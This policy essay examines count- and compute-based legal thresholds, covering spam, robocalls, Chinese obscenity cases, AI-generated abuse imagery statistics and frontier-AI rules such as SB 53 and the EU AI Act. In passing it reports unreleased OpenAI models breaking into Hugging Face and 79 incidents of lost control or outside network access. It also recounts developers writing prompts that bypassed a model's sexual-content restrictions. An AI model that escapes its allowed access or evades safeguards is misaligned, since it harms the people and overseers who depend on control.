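User counts work better for harms that are rare or small for each person but add up across an audience. Suppose a change to a chatbot causes a mental health crisis in one of every 100,000 users. That is 10 people if the chatbot has 1 million users, and about 1,860 if it has 185.6 million, as ChatGPT search does. The same applies to election misinformation, dangerous products and the loss of visitors to news sites. Designation also makes such harms easier to discover, because approved researchers can request data from the company.

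Counts of real people are also less prone to the inflation that undermined the image table, because no service can have more users in the EU than the EU has inhabitants. The Commission must adjust the DSA threshold when the EU's population changes by at least 5%. As long as companies can tell people from AI agents, 45 million users will mean roughly the same reach in ten years as now.

A user count doesn't measure how long people use a service. If 2 million people each spend two hours a day with an AI companion, their use totals 4 million hours a day. An online shop that 80 million people each visit for ten minutes a month gets about 440,000 hours of use a day, a ninth as much, yet only the shop crosses the DSA threshold. For harms that come from long use, such as emotional dependence, total hours would be a better measure of exposure.

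The case for revenue tests is simpler. Much of the cost of writing a safety plan or hiring an evaluator is about the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of a $500 million company's revenue and 20% of a $10 million company's. Exempting small companies is reasonable when the duty is expensive and most of them pose little risk. An exemption is much harder to justify for cheap duties such as reporting a serious incident, which SB 53 requires of every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

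## Counting outputs when each one costs almost nothing

User counts measure how many people a service reaches. Laws on spam, robocalls, defamation and obscene material often count messages sent, calls placed, posts viewed or pictures made instead. A high count can indicate that somebody spent time and money producing the items, or that many people received them. Sending text, voices and pictures had become cheap long before AI made producing them nearly free. Each view still takes a person's attention, which is limited, so a count of views should keep more of its meaning than a count of files.

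### Bulk email

Section 1037 of the US criminal code covers commercial email sent by deceptive means, such as hacked computers, forged headers or accounts registered under false names. The offense requires more than 100 messages in a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year, and normally carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to three years if the sender exceeds 2,500 messages in a day, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 in a year, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. Someone who sends 684 messages every day stays below all three of the higher limits.

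A language model can now write each of those messages separately. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025, it charged $1 per million tokens the model reads and $5 per million it writes. Suppose each message takes 500 tokens of instructions and facts about the recipient, and the finished text is 250 tokens long, or a bit under 200 words. Then 2,500 messages cost

2,500 × (500 × $1 + 250 × $5) / 1,000,000 ≈ $4.38.

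At the same price, 25,000 messages cost $44 and 250,000 cost $438. A person who spent five minutes on each message would need 208 hours to write 2,500, which comes to about $4,200 at $20 an hour.

But spammers who sent 2,500 messages wrote one and copied it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Criminal Spam Act of 2003* (2003), a report on the bill that proposed this section, already described spammers sending millions of emails "at an extremely low cost." The committee was worried about the burden on everyone else, and cited an estimate that spam would cost US businesses more than $10 billion that year in lost productivity and extra equipment. The count still measures that burden about as well as it did in 2003. If deleting an unwanted message takes five seconds, 2,500 of them waste about three and a half hours of other people's time, and 250,000 waste almost 350 hours.

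A single message can now do more harm. Suppose a mass mailing fools one recipient in 10,000, while a message that mentions the recipient's employer and a recent purchase fools one in 200. Fifty tailored messages would then fool as many people as 2,500 mass-mailed copies, but 50 is too few even for the basic offense. These rates are invented, but the threshold could miss serious cases even if the gap were much smaller. Tailored messages are probably also harder to block, since a filter can't detect them by finding the same text thousands of times.

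Congress addressed part of this problem by giving prosecutors other grounds for seeking a longer sentence. Causing a $5,000 loss within a year or falsely registering 20 accounts also raises the maximum to three years. If the sender sent the messages to further another felony, such as fraud, the maximum is five years at any volume above the basic minimum. According to a related provision on govinfo, Congress also told the Sentencing Commission to consider longer sentences for spammers who harvested addresses from websites or generated them at random. These facts describe a sender's methods better than the number of messages does, although software has also made it easy to harvest addresses and register accounts.

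### The New Hampshire robocalls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for the November election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to produce the recording with AI. A calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

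The US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) explains the calculation:

3,000 calls × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000.

The $1,000 was the FCC's usual starting amount for mass calls with a falsified caller ID, and the agency doubled it because Kramer had acted deliberately, caused substantial harm and interfered with an election. The 3,000 was the number of calls its staff had checked. The FCC defends this as practical, because checking every call can take a long time and a penalty based on a sample can still punish and deter. At the same rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been $19.2 million. If the staff had checked only 1,500, it would have been $3 million, so the count used in the formula partly reflected how much checking the staff did.

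Other cases suggest that the FCC doesn't fine callers a fixed amount per call. Telecompetitor's *FCC Proposes $5.1 Million Robocalling Fine, First Under TRACED Act* covers a $225 million penalty for about a billion calls and a proposed penalty against Jacob Wohl and John Burkman, whose calls discouraged people from voting by mail. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor September 2023* (2023), a law firm's newsletter, covers a third case.

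| Case | Calls | Penalty | Penalty per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkman and Wohl (proposed) | 1,141 | $5.1 million | $4,500 |
| Steve Kramer | 9,581 | $6 million | $626 |
| Calls to toll-free numbers | 9,763,599 | $116.2 million | $11.90 |
| Texas telemarketers | About 1 billion | $225 million | $0.23 |

The cases involve different violations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the penalty per call falls by a factor of about 20,000 from the smallest case to the largest. At $1,000 a call, the Texas telemarketers would have owed a trillion dollars. A penalty per item that is reasonable for a thousand items can become absurd when a computer makes a billion, and the regulator then has to set the total some other way.

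The content of Kramer's message accounted for at most half of the fine. The FCC penalized Kramer for displaying a false phone number, which belonged to the family of a prominent local Democrat, with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency notes that this violation does not depend on what the caller says. It used the cloned voice and the false advice as evidence of intent and as reasons to double the fine. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse Kramer of breaking the separate restrictions on robocalls. State prosecutors charged Kramer over the content, with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

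The number of calls is reasonable but imperfect evidence of reach. Kramer told investigators that the list covered 5,000 people, so some may have received more than one call. The number of calls is poor evidence of planning. Kramer chose the word "malarkey" because Biden was known for it, and searched campaign finance records for a phone number that voters would trust. He did this work before the first call, and it would have been the same for ten calls or a million.

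### Views and reposts in Chinese defamation law

China has a threshold based on audience size. Defamation is a crime there only when the circumstances are "serious." The Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2013), which is still valid, defines that term for online posts. A false post qualifies once people have "actually" clicked on or viewed it 5,000 times or forwarded it 500 times (translation from China Law & Practice, *Legislation roundup*, 2013). The maximum sentence is three years (Creemers, *China's New Rules for Online Expression*, 2013).

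A defamatory post can also qualify as serious without reaching the count. China Daily (2015) lists other grounds, including severe harm to the victim or the victim's family, such as mental illness or suicide, and an official penalty for defamation in the previous two years.

The ease of generating text does little to weaken the view threshold. Someone could have a model produce a thousand versions of a false story, each of which gets only ten views. But under the interpretation, views of one person's defamatory posts are added up over a year, however many versions there are, so the total would be 10,000. Police would have to connect the accounts to the same person, though, and that gets harder as automated accounts get easier to run.

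Automated readers are a bigger problem. Bots can push a post past 5,000 views without anyone else seeing it, and the author may not be responsible, since an enemy could buy the views. The word "actually" gives courts grounds to exclude fake views, if the platform can identify them. Reposts are even easier to fake. The rule implicitly equates one repost with ten views, but a repost by a bot without followers reaches nobody.

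Even an accurate count of human readers does not measure the harm to the victim. A false accusation against a senior official will usually attract more readers than one against a neighbor, who may suffer more from it. Posts about powerful people therefore cross the threshold sooner. In Human Rights Watch's *China Draconian Legal Interpretation Threatens Online Freedom* (2013), the group's China director, Sophie Richardson, called whistleblowers and government critics "the real target" of the new penalties.

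### Counting chats in the Alien Chat case

The developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, were the first in China to face prison because of sexual conversations between users and a chatbot. They launched the app in June 2023, connected it to a language model from outside China and wrote instructions that bypassed the model's restrictions on sexual content. When they were arrested in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid, and the developers had collected 3.63 million yuan, roughly $500,000.

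Nobody read all the conversations. According to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the *Yangtse Evening Post*, police drew a random sample of 150 paying users. They had 12,495 chat segments, of which examiners judged 3,618 to be obscene. Those came from 141 of the 150 users. If the sample is representative, about 94% of paying users received obscene text, and the total for all of them was

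(3,618 / 150) × 24,000 ≈ 580,000 segments.

The difference between 3,618 and 580,000 could affect the length of a prison sentence. China's general thresholds for online obscenity come from the Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Interpretation of Some Questions on Concretely Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2004). For profit-making cases, the criminal threshold is 200 pictures, articles or messages. Five times that number makes the crime "serious," with three to ten years in prison, and 25 times makes it "especially serious," with at least ten. If each segment counts as one message, the 3,618 in the sampled chats fall in the serious tier, while the estimate of 580,000 for all paying users is more than 100 times the minimum for the top tier.

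In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to 18 months. The four-year sentence is far below the top tier's minimum, although the fees alone were also high enough for that tier. The court therefore either did not apply the table mechanically or found strong grounds for leniency.

On appeal, the defense argued that users had elicited the obscene replies and that private conversations did limited harm to society. The trial court had accepted that the chats did not spread, but had emphasized that the quantity, the number of members and the income were all far above the thresholds (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). On December 3, 2026, the appeal court changed the offense to "producing and disseminating" but left both sentences unchanged,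 according to 刘's *Beijing News* report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026).

The number of segments is a poor measure of reach, because each segment had only one reader, who had asked for it. The estimated 580,000 segments went to about 22,600 people, many of them counted dozens of times. The number is also a poor measure of what the developers did. They wrote the instructions and built the app, after which every message a customer typed increased the count without further work by the developers.

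A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, dealt with the same problem for pictures. Six people had built a chatbot that also produced obscene images at users' request. Between January and September 2025 it generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, and took in $24,000, or about six cents per image. The court examined 12,500 of the stills and all the animations, and found more than 9,000 of those stills and 5,000 of the animations obscene. Since the top tier starts at 5,000 pictures, each defendant could have faced at least ten years. But the court classed the offense only as serious and imposed sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

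The income, about 170,000 yuan, was 17 times the basic threshold, which puts the case in the serious tier. The outcome is therefore consistent with the income but not with the number of pictures. The judge's comments in 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in China's *Legal Daily*, support this reading. The judge said courts should punish mass production and wide distribution severely, but reasonably discount numbers inflated by one-click generation. The judge also said courts should distinguish images made in bulk from those made on request, and public distribution from private exchanges.

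China's top court and prosecutors had taken a similar approach to cheap cloud storage in 2017. They told lower courts not to rely on quantity alone when people sold or shared obscene files through cloud drives, and to consider factors such as how widely the files had spread and how much money the seller had made. The correction is sensible, but it gives up much of the predictability the table was meant to provide. The Yuyao judgment, for example, doesn't show how much a court should discount a count of 370,000 images.

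### AI-generated abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, assessed 13 AI-generated videos as criminal in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also gives figures for reports and for all files, which grew much more slowly. The 2024 total in the table below is the two-year total of 15,036 minus the 2025 figure, and assumes that the IWF counted both the same way.

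| AI-generated material assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic material | 193 | 491 | 2.5 times |
| Images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | 1.15 times |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times |

None of these figures measures how much of this material exists. The charity cautions that the number of videos depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Several video models that anyone can download also came out in 2025. The charity's analysts think some people switched from making stills to videos, but the charity does not record this.

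The number of illegal images found depends heavily on where analysts look. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which the charity's staff found over 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark web forum in one month. They judged 27% of the images they assessed to be illegal. That search therefore found thousands of illegal images, compared with 8,029 images and videos from all sources in 2025.

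A shift from stills to video would also distort any law that counts images. Under the US rule that a video equals 75 images, the roughly 7,000 files from 2024 count as about 8,000 images, and the 8,029 files from 2025 count as about 263,000. The legal count would have risen 33-fold while the number of files rose by 15%.

A table that ends at 600 images is an even weaker measure of an individual offender's conduct once a generator can return hundreds of files for one request. If it returns 100 at a time, six requests are enough to reach the top step, and the person may never look at most of the files. IWF analysts describe other offenders who use powerful hardware and complicated methods that can take months to master. Someone who spent months on 50 realistic images gets a lower count than someone who spent a few minutes on 600, so the table can rank the offender who put in less effort and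 planning as the more serious one.

Volume alone can no longer show persistence either, because a generator can produce thousands of images in one night. Dates are better evidence. Requests on 200 separate days show persistence whether they produced 200 files or 200,000.

The number of files still determines much of investigators' workload. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that realistic synthetic images make it harder to tell which pictures show a real child who may need help. They also warn that AI-edited images can hide details police use to identify victims. If checking a file takes a minute, 600 files take ten hours and 60,000 take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

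AI generation makes the number of files an even rougher guide to the number of victims. Some files show no real person, but many draw on real children, either because someone altered a child's photograph or because a model was trained on abuse images. Files also differ in severity. Of the AI-generated material that the IWF assessed over the two years, 65% of the videos were in the most serious category used in England and Wales, compared with 33% of the images.

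### When scale is the harm

Lawmakers still have a reason to count outputs, despite the problems described so far. Some kinds of volume do more harm now that generation is nearly free, and that harm may be almost impossible to see in a single item.

Suppose a hotline can review 1,000 reports of child abuse a day and receives 900. Someone then uses a model to send it another 300 plausible but false reports every day, each of which might look like an honest mistake. The backlog grows by 200 a day, so after 30 days 6,000 reports are waiting, and a new genuine report takes six days to reach an analyst. At the model price above, and assuming that a report costs as much to write as an email, the month of false reports costs about $16.

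The harm in this example isn't proportional to the number of false reports, because the trouble begins only at 100 a day, when the hotline runs out of spare capacity. If the same person sent 50 a day, the staff would still keep up and genuine reports would hardly wait. A threshold suits this kind of harm very well, but the right number depends on the institution receiving the items. A large email provider wouldn't notice 2,500 extra messages, while a small town's planning office might take a year to read them.

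Cheap generation also changes what deters people. Suppose each message earns its sender an average of *r* and costs *c* to produce, and the sender has a probability *q* of having to pay a fine of *F* for it. Sending another message is worthwhile as long as

*r* > *c* + *qF*.

When a message takes five minutes to write, *c* is about $1.67, and nobody would write one to earn a cent. With a model, *c* is less than a fifth of a cent, so production costs no longer stop anyone. If one message in a hundred leads to a fine, each fine has to exceed about 83 cents to make another message unprofitable. Where production costs used to limit volume, a penalty that grows with the number of messages may now be the only limit.

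Existing rules don't do this very well. Under §1037, a sender who passes 250,000 messages in a year faces no higher maximum sentence for sending another million. The FCC's formula sets a fine for each call, but the agency fined Kramer for only a sample of his calls, so the other 6,581 added nothing to the total.

This argument has a limit even as a case for fines. A tenth message to the same person usually does less harm than the first, so a count of messages can exaggerate reach when the sender has few recipients. Counting recipients, as laws that count users do, avoids this problem but would miss the harm in the hotline example, where all the false reports went to one recipient. The right count depends on whether the law protects an audience or an institution with limited capacity.

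The argument is even weaker as a reason for longer prison terms. The purpose of a fine can be just to make spam unprofitable, but a prison sentence is also supposed to reflect how guilty the offender is. Someone who asks for 500 outputs has made nearly the same decision as someone who asks for 50. The larger request may mean ten times as much work for investigators, which is a real harm, but it doesn't show even twice as much planning.

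## Alternatives to a fixed number, and ways of keeping one current

The sentencing record suggests an argument against the thresholds in AI law. Congress chose image counts because they seemed to separate serious offenders from minor ones. Images then became nearly free while the thresholds stayed the same, and by 2019 more than three-quarters of defendants were in the highest tier. Computation also gets cheaper every year, so thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP should fail in the same way.

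Four differences between prison sentences and AI rules bear on this argument, and not all of them favor compute.

### How far the comparison holds

A compute threshold mostly selects models for review, while the image table adds years to a sentence. A regulator can review a harmless model that crosses the threshold and take no further action, which is a good answer to the worry about saturation. Saturation is also a long way off. The highest forecast for 2028 is 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Hugging Face hosts more than one million models. The image table was much easier to saturate because it applies only to people convicted of the same few offenses.

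This defense gets weaker as the duties get heavier. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information. If California adds compulsory testing for the same developers, any developer covered by mistake will have to do much more than write a report.

Sentencing also judges past acts, while AI rules try to limit future hazard. A large image collection became poor evidence of guilt once it no longer took effort to build. A compute threshold isn't meant to measure guilt, so cheaper hardware can't undermine it in that way. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is equally capable whether the computing cost $70 million or $7 million. This difference removes most of the resemblance between compute thresholds and image counts. Compute thresholds still resemble weight thresholds for fentanyl, because better algorithms get more capability from each operation, much as a more potent drug has more doses per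 gram.

However, a regulator who has to act before training starts has little to go on besides the proxy, while a judge who distrusts the image count can read the defendant's messages and criminal record.

Mistakes also have different costs. The image count can add more than two years to a recommended prison sentence. A wrongly covered developer loses some money, while a missed model might contribute to a disaster. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs *L*, the legal duties would prevent a share *r* of such disasters, and compliance costs *k*. Covering the model is worthwhile if

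*p* × *r* × *L* > *k*.

If compliance costs $2 million, the duties prevent one disaster in ten and a disaster costs $1 billion, it makes sense to cover any model with more than a 2% chance of causing one. For a $100 billion disaster, the cutoff falls to 0.02%. Criminal courts make the opposite trade, letting some guilty people go to avoid punishing innocent ones. This reasoning supports a threshold that catches many harmless models, but such a threshold would have to be low. It doesn't support a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that misses some of the best models.

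The last difference is that developers can plan around a number. People who collect illegal images apparently don't, since the median collection would hardly be 4,265 images if many of them were trying to stay below 600. AI developers budget their computing in advance and employ lawyers. Evasion is also cheap near the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer who cuts a training run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁶ gives up

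log 1.2 / log 3 ≈ 0.17 years,

or about two months of algorithmic progress. Here the sentencing record makes compute thresholds look better than they are. There is no public evidence that a leading company has trained a model with less compute to avoid a law, and ordinary efficiency gains could explain why, as McCandlish disclosed, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But heavier duties would give companies more reason to try.

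Sentencing history is therefore a poor guide to saturation in AI, a fairly good guide to under-inclusion, and an even better guide to how lawmakers choose thresholds. Congress took its methamphetamine thresholds from those for PCP, and American legislatures have copied 10²⁶ FLOP from one law to the next. New York adopted California's wording in March 2026, dropping its own minimum training cost and its coverage of distilled models. Illinois and a draft bill in the US House also use 10²⁶ FLOP. In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* found no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. The first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, more than a year after President Biden's order introduced the number.

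### Judging the alternatives

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires a yearly review of the law's definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's website, reviewers must consider whether people can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it.

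Compute does well on all three practical criteria, which helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing it. But none of these criteria measures how well a definition identifies dangerous models. That is covered only by the general instruction that definitions should reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. A replacement for compute should identify dangerous models better without doing too much worse on the practical criteria.

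| What triggers the duties | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Usually | Yes | Partly | Efficiently trained models |
| Capability tests | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Distance from the best models | Roughly | No | For released models | Old dangers in cheaper models |
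| Company's research spending | Yes | Fairly | With an audit | Small, efficient developers |
| Incidents | No | Depends on the definition | Often not | Harm that hasn't happened yet |
| Several criteria combined | Depends on the criteria | No | Partly | Depends on how they combine |
| Compute, revised on schedule | Until the next revision | Yes | Partly | Whatever changes between revisions |

### Testing what a model can do

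A law could apply to any model that shows a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Such a test would measure hazard much more directly than a count of operations does. OpenAI used a threshold of this kind when it paused some work on its Astra model in August 2026. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the capabilities these laws address, and update it regularly.

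Test results come too late to trigger security requirements during training, and they depend on how hard the tester tries. A DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of software problems in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. If a law covered models that solve at least half of those problems, it would cover this one only if the test allowed enough attempts. The law would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time available, and each of those choices could go out of date, as a FLOP count does. A developer could also put little effort into testing its model in order to stay exempt.

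Outside evaluators reduce that problem but may depend on the companies they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they keep getting work, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost. The state's expert panel suggested that officials consider assigning evaluators themselves.

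Regulators would still need a cheap way to decide which models to test. If a thorough evaluation costs $50,000, testing 1,000 models costs $50 million, and most of that would go to models that pose no serious danger. This supports Heim and Koessler's proposal to use capability tests as a second stage, after screening by compute.

### Measuring distance from the best models

A relative definition, such as "no more than a year behind the best" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, has the advantage of keeping up with AI progress without having to be revised.

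EU law already contains an alternative to a fixed number. The AI Act's duties for systemic risk apply to models with "high-impact capabilities," which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The legal test therefore changes as AI improves, even though the compute threshold stays the same, but only for developers willing to contest the presumption with the Commission.

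A rough calculation shows where a one-year definition would fall in FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency triples, the leader of a year ago had the equivalent of a twelfth of today's leading compute. Taking 10²⁷ FLOP as the figure for today's leading models, a developer using current algorithms would cross the line at

10²⁷ / 12 ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That figure is surprisingly close to California's threshold. In another year the line would be at about 3.3 × 10²⁶. However, models of similar ability may differ tenfold in compute, so the calculation is of little use for judging any single model.

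A relative definition is bad at containing a particular danger. Suppose the leading company trains a model in January 2027 that could help someone make a biological weapon, and smaller developers reach the same ability two years later. Their models would be exempt because they were two years behind the best, although the ability would be just as dangerous and many more people could afford it. A developer also has to guess how fast its rivals will improve, and it can't compare its model with one that a competitor keeps secret.

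A law can also choose which companies to cover by ranking them. On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit how much computing leading developers can devote to AI that builds more capable AI. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

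A list of the five labs moving fastest stays at five even if every lab speeds up. Ranking is also easier to justify in AI regulation than in sentencing, because a regulator with a small staff has to choose which labs to focus on. But the sixth lab might be almost identical to the fifth, and a lab could join or leave the list because of something a rival did. The regulator would also still have to find a good measure of how fast each lab is moving.

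### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI rules should apply to certain large companies rather than to certain models. They suggest covering companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, such as $1 billion. A covered company's duties would extend to its research models, security and internal use of AI, regardless of how much compute any one model used. Such a rule would have automatically covered the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

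A spending threshold measures effort directly (*E* in the earlier formula, *Q* = *E*/*c*), so cheaper chips alone don't bring more companies over it. They can bring more companies over a compute threshold, because the quantity of compute *Q* that the same effort buys rises as the cost per unit *c* falls.

Gains in training efficiency make it easier to build a powerful model below a fixed compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, the cost of the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

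| Years from now | Cost of computing that now costs $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $240 million |
| 2 | $57 million |
| 3 | $13 million |

If the threshold were meant to measure danger, a fixed dollar amount would therefore become under-inclusive faster than a fixed FLOP count. Adjusting it for inflation would make this slightly worse. The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have raised its dollar amounts every year with consumer prices. That adjustment makes sense for fraud losses, or for an amount that represents what a company can afford, but the cost of a given AI capability has been falling steeply.

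A threshold based on a company's AI research spending works best for identifying the organizations likely to reach new abilities first. Leading developers spend far more on experiments, staff and failed attempts than on any final training run, so a company that learns to train more efficiently will probably still have a huge research budget. A company also knows its budget in advance, and an auditor can check it. Deciding what counts as AI research is harder at a firm such as Amazon, where customers and researchers use the same data centers.

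*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expresses caution about thresholds based on general features of a company, such as headcount. These can cover a large firm that does little AI development and miss a small one at the frontier. Spending on AI research is a more specific measure and avoids much of the first problem, but a small team that distills someone else's model could still spend far less than $1 billion.

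### Waiting for an incident

An incident trigger doesn't need a proxy for severity, because the duty starts when something goes wrong. Similarly, the 20-year minimum sentence in US drug law applies when someone dies from the drug, regardless of its weight. In AI law, the usual examples are duties to report an incident and powers to order a shutdown.

In November 2026, California's panel recommended widening the range of incidents that developers must report and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Its proposal would also let the state order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

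Such a rule can't prevent the first incident, and nobody can know before training whether the rule will apply. Its simplicity depends on how "incident" is defined. The current definition left out the Hugging Face break-in, probably because nobody was hurt.

Verification is hard because outsiders may never learn of an incident that stays inside a company or that the victim can't trace. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see that someone had broken into its systems. According to Focal News, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or models had gained access to outside networks.

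Counting reports can also reward companies for not looking for incidents. If one company has 10 incidents and detects 90% of them, while another has 40 and detects 20%, the first reports nine and the second reports eight. A regulator that judged them by their reports would investigate the more careful company first. Required monitoring, which OpenAI itself asked California for, would help a lot.

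Duties to report incidents can apply to developers of any size, since even a two-person company can email the state if it loses control of an AI agent. A shutdown power doesn't need a compute threshold either, because an emergency is dangerous regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

### Combining criteria

Most proposals now combine several numerical criteria, and the effect depends on whether a developer must meet all of them or only one to be covered. Suppose there are 200 dangerous models and 800 harmless ones, and two criteria each cover 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, with independent errors. Requiring both criteria would cover, on average, 128 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones. Requiring only one would cover 192 dangerous models and 152 harmless ones.

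| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Chance that a covered model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| Both criteria | 128 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 94% |
| Either criterion | 192 of 200 | 152 of 800 | 56% |

It is sensible to require that a developer meet both criteria before imposing expensive duties, and to accept either one when the duties are cheap. In practice, the two rules would differ less than they would if the criteria made independent mistakes, which they rarely do. Compute and revenue tend to rise together, for example, so both are likely to miss the same small, efficient developer. Combining two very different criteria, such as research spending and a capability test, would help more.

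SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, which keeps the burden on small companies low but makes under-inclusion worse. The EU instead lets a model qualify through either its compute or a decision by the Commission.

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how complicated this can get. Its definition of a covered company lists six criteria:

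- a market value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or a number that a commission sets later
- more than 500 employees working on AI

The measure also separately requires the company's systems to have frontier capabilities. A large developer would have little doubt that the measure covers it, but a smaller one could need accountants, lawyers and engineers to find out. Only the compute criterion includes a way to adjust its number. The dollar amounts and the headcount could become outdated just as easily, and a private company's market value is uncertain between funding rounds.

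### Revising the number on a schedule

The smallest fix is to keep the compute threshold and change the number regularly. This preserves nearly all of the threshold's practical advantages, but it is hard to decide who may change the number, how often, and in which direction.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the EU threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that changes details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission does not appear to have used this power. In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10²⁵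 FLOP.

California's Department of Technology has a weaker role because it can only advise the legislature. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and it accepted public comments for the report until June 1, 2026. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, listed no report as filed.

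Legislators had considered stronger versions, including one that gave the attorney general rulemaking power, which they cut from SB 53. According to the California Legislature, SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year, starting by January 1, 2027, with a board's approval. If the governor had signed the bill in 2024, the agency would now be finishing its first revision.

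How often to revise a threshold depends on how quickly it goes out of date. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability is too high by a factor of 1.3 after three months, 3 after a year and 243 after five years. Annual revision therefore seems about right, because a threefold error is tolerable for a filter when similar models can differ tenfold in compute.

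Becker's bill would require California's emergency services office to adjust its limits on computing every quarter. Quarterly revision would make the limits more accurate but harder to plan for, because a long training run could start under one limit and finish under another. A legislature could avoid this by applying the limit in force when training began.

A formula could also keep the threshold current without any meetings. For instance, the law could halve the threshold every eight months. But the estimate behind that rate has a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the formula would cut the threshold to about a twenty-third of its original value. If the true halving time were 14 months, the threshold should have fallen only to about a sixth, so the formula would set it almost four times too low. An official with up-to-date evidence and the authority to change the threshold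 would probably do better.

Under Section 22757.14, the definition of a frontier model is meant to cover "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." This favors a threshold that moves with the leading models over one tied to a fixed danger, which would normally mean raising the number. But if some leading models use less than 10²⁶ FLOP, raising it would exclude more of the models the definition is meant to cover. The department could recommend a lower number for now, or a power to designate individual models, as the EU has. Designation would be more precise than a lower number, but less simple and harder for developers to predict.

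### What California's panel and Carnegie propose

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts, recommends much heavier obligations than SB 53 imposes. The governor's summary lists baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing during training, development and release, and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs more capable successors.

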